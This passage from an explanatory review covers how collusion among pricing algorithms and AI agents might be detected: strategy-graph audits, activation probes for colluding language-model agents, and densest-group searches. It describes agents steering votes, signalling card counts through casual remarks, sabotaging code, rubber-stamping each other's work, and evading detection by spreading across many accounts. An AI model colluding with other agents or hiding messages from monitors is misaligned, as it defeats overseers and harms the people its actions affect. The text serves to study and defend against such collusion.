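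### Collusion without messages

Pricing algorithms can collude without sending messages. Hammond and colleagues describe German petrol stations that adopted such algorithms from 2017. The stations' margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, which suggests that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high. An interaction graph of two sellers has two nodes and at most one edge, so it can't help determine whether they are colluding.

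*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) uses a graph whose nodes are combinations of prices. If two firms can each set a low, medium or high price, the graph has nine nodes. Each firm's algorithm chooses its next price based on the last pair of prices, so every node has exactly one arrow, which leads to the next pair.

If the firms compete, all nine arrows can lead straight to the pair low–low, where the prices stay. To keep prices high, the firms need a way to discourage undercutting. In one example, any departure from high–high leads first to low–low, which punishes the firm that undercut, and only then back to high–high. The routes from all eight other states therefore run through low–low. Eschenbaum and Meylahn look for this pattern with three measures:

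- **Bottleneck:** the largest number of states whose route to the final prices runs through a single state along the way
- **Direct entries:** the average number of states that lead straight to each of the final states
- **Return time:** the average number of steps to the final prices.

The table shows how these measures correlate with a collusion index, which is 0 when profits are at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level. The first row covers every equilibrium of the three-price game, and the others use pricing policies that algorithms learned by trial and error. In the last row, half the pairs consist of algorithms that had trained with different partners, which usually makes collusion break down.

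| Policies | Number | Bottleneck | Direct entries | Return time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibria with three prices | 101 | +0.94 | −0.83 | +0.87 |
| Q-learning, 15 prices | 1,800 | +0.67 | −0.67 | +0.57 |
| Decentralised Q-learning, five prices | 600 | +0.66 | −0.41 | +0.55 |
| Original and rematched pairs | 1,000 | +0.69 | −0.60 | +0.18 |

The bottleneck and direct entries are fairly consistent signals, but a correlation of 0.67 accounts for less than half the variation in the index. The measures also miss firms that would punish undercutting by keeping prices low forever. In the three-price game, 27 of the 28 equilibria that look competitive involve this punishment, although the learning algorithms rarely adopted such strategies. Eschenbaum and Meylahn stress that their method is a screen and can't establish collusion, because a bottleneck may have an innocent cause and there is no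 agreed cutoff.

The auditor needs to query a fixed copy of each algorithm, but doesn't need its code, its training data or an estimate of demand. With 15 possible prices per firm, there are only 225 states to check for two firms, but there would be 759,375 for five.

DkS is not useful on a graph of this kind because each state has only one outgoing arrow. Any k states therefore have at most k arrows among them, and almost any connected set comes close to this limit. The path that prices take after a deviation is what distinguishes collusion.

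Copies of one language model might also coordinate without communicating. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models. They also discuss the possibility that an agent facing a near-copy of itself will cooperate because it reasons that the other is likely to make the same choice. Such coordination would not appear in a graph of messages.

A graph of similar behaviour would have the opposite problem, because honest copies that gave the same answer would form a dense group. An auditor would need to know how often copies agree when they have no reason to collude. This may be easier to measure for AI agents than for people, because the auditor can run fresh copies separately on the same tasks and use how often they agree as the null model.

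### Evidence from inside the models

Agents that do communicate can sometimes hide a message in ordinary-looking text. An interaction graph would still record the contact if the platform logs the channel they used, but the graph and the transcript might both look normal. Rose and colleagues therefore look at activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text.

Rose and colleagues trained their detectors on committees of four agents that voted on a decision. In half of the 100 runs, two of the agents first agreed in a private channel to steer the vote. A simple classifier, called a probe, learned to tell colluders from honest agents by their activations and gave each agent a score. The researchers then combined the four scores in several ways, such as taking the highest score or subtracting the average of the lowest two from the average of the highest two.

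The detectors worked almost perfectly on a blackjack game in which one agent counted cards and signalled the count to a partner through casual remarks. On each of four models, the best method would give a randomly chosen colluding game a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one at least 99% of the time. A language model that read the transcripts caught only 11 of 20 colluding games, even with examples from the probes' training data.

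Results were weaker in other settings. Rose and colleagues tested six other types of scenario, including sabotaging code and manipulating share prices. At a threshold that flagged 1% of honest runs, the best method on the model Llama-3.1-70B detected only 38% of colluding runs.

Transfer was also poor when agents had no instructions to collude. In one experiment, two agents had to check each other's work but couldn't see enough of it to check it properly. Agents approved the work anyway in 229 of 480 rounds, and they put their coordination into words in only two of those. The best of five methods ranked a colluding round above an honest one 73% of the time, and three were no better than guessing. Rose and colleagues aren't sure how many of these agents were colluding and how many judged badly.

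Their detectors also have to search for an unknown group of colluders, but this search is much easier than DkS. If each agent has its own score and a group's score is the sum, the best group of k is the k agents with the highest scores, which sorting finds immediately, even among thousands of agents. DkS is hard because an agent's contribution depends on who else is in the group.

The main drawback is that auditors need access to a model's activations. All four models have public weights, so anyone can read their activations. For a closed model, an outside auditor would need the developer's help, and a platform that hosts agents from several companies would need help from each company. A platform needs only its own logs to build an interaction graph.

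### Where a densest-k search might fit

The hardness of DkS matters little for small teams, because thirty agents form only about a billion groups, which a computer can check one by one. The shortage of data is a more serious problem, since two colluders share only one edge, which isn't enough to tell them apart from two agents that work well together. With thousands of agents, there are too many groups to check, but the fast methods that work on large social networks should run just as well on graphs of agents.

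On a large platform, many of the densest groups would be teams that a developer built to work together. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists telling harmful collusion from useful cooperation as one of the main open problems. If developers had to declare their teams, an auditor could ignore links within each team and search for dense groups of agents with no declared reason to cooperate.

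Accounts are also a less reliable guide to who is acting. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can copy an agent, or change it slightly, at almost no cost, so the new version may not inherit the original's bad reputation. Suppose each of the 20 ring members in the running example split its activity among five accounts. The ring's 95 links would then connect 100 accounts, and its density would fall from 0.5 to about 0.02, barely above the background's 0.01. The links would provide about 17 nats of information, far less than the roughly 557 needed to single out a group of 100. One agent that posts under 20 names could also look like a ring of 20.

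A platform that verifies who runs each agent could avoid both errors by treating all of an owner's accounts as a single node. DkS would probably work best in a large market with verified, unrelated owners, whose agents have few innocent reasons to interact often. Researchers could test this by planting agents with instructions to collude, much as they have planted rings in data on human reviewers. But Rose and colleagues' probes transferred poorly from instructed to spontaneous collusion, so results from planted agents might not apply to agents that collude without instructions.
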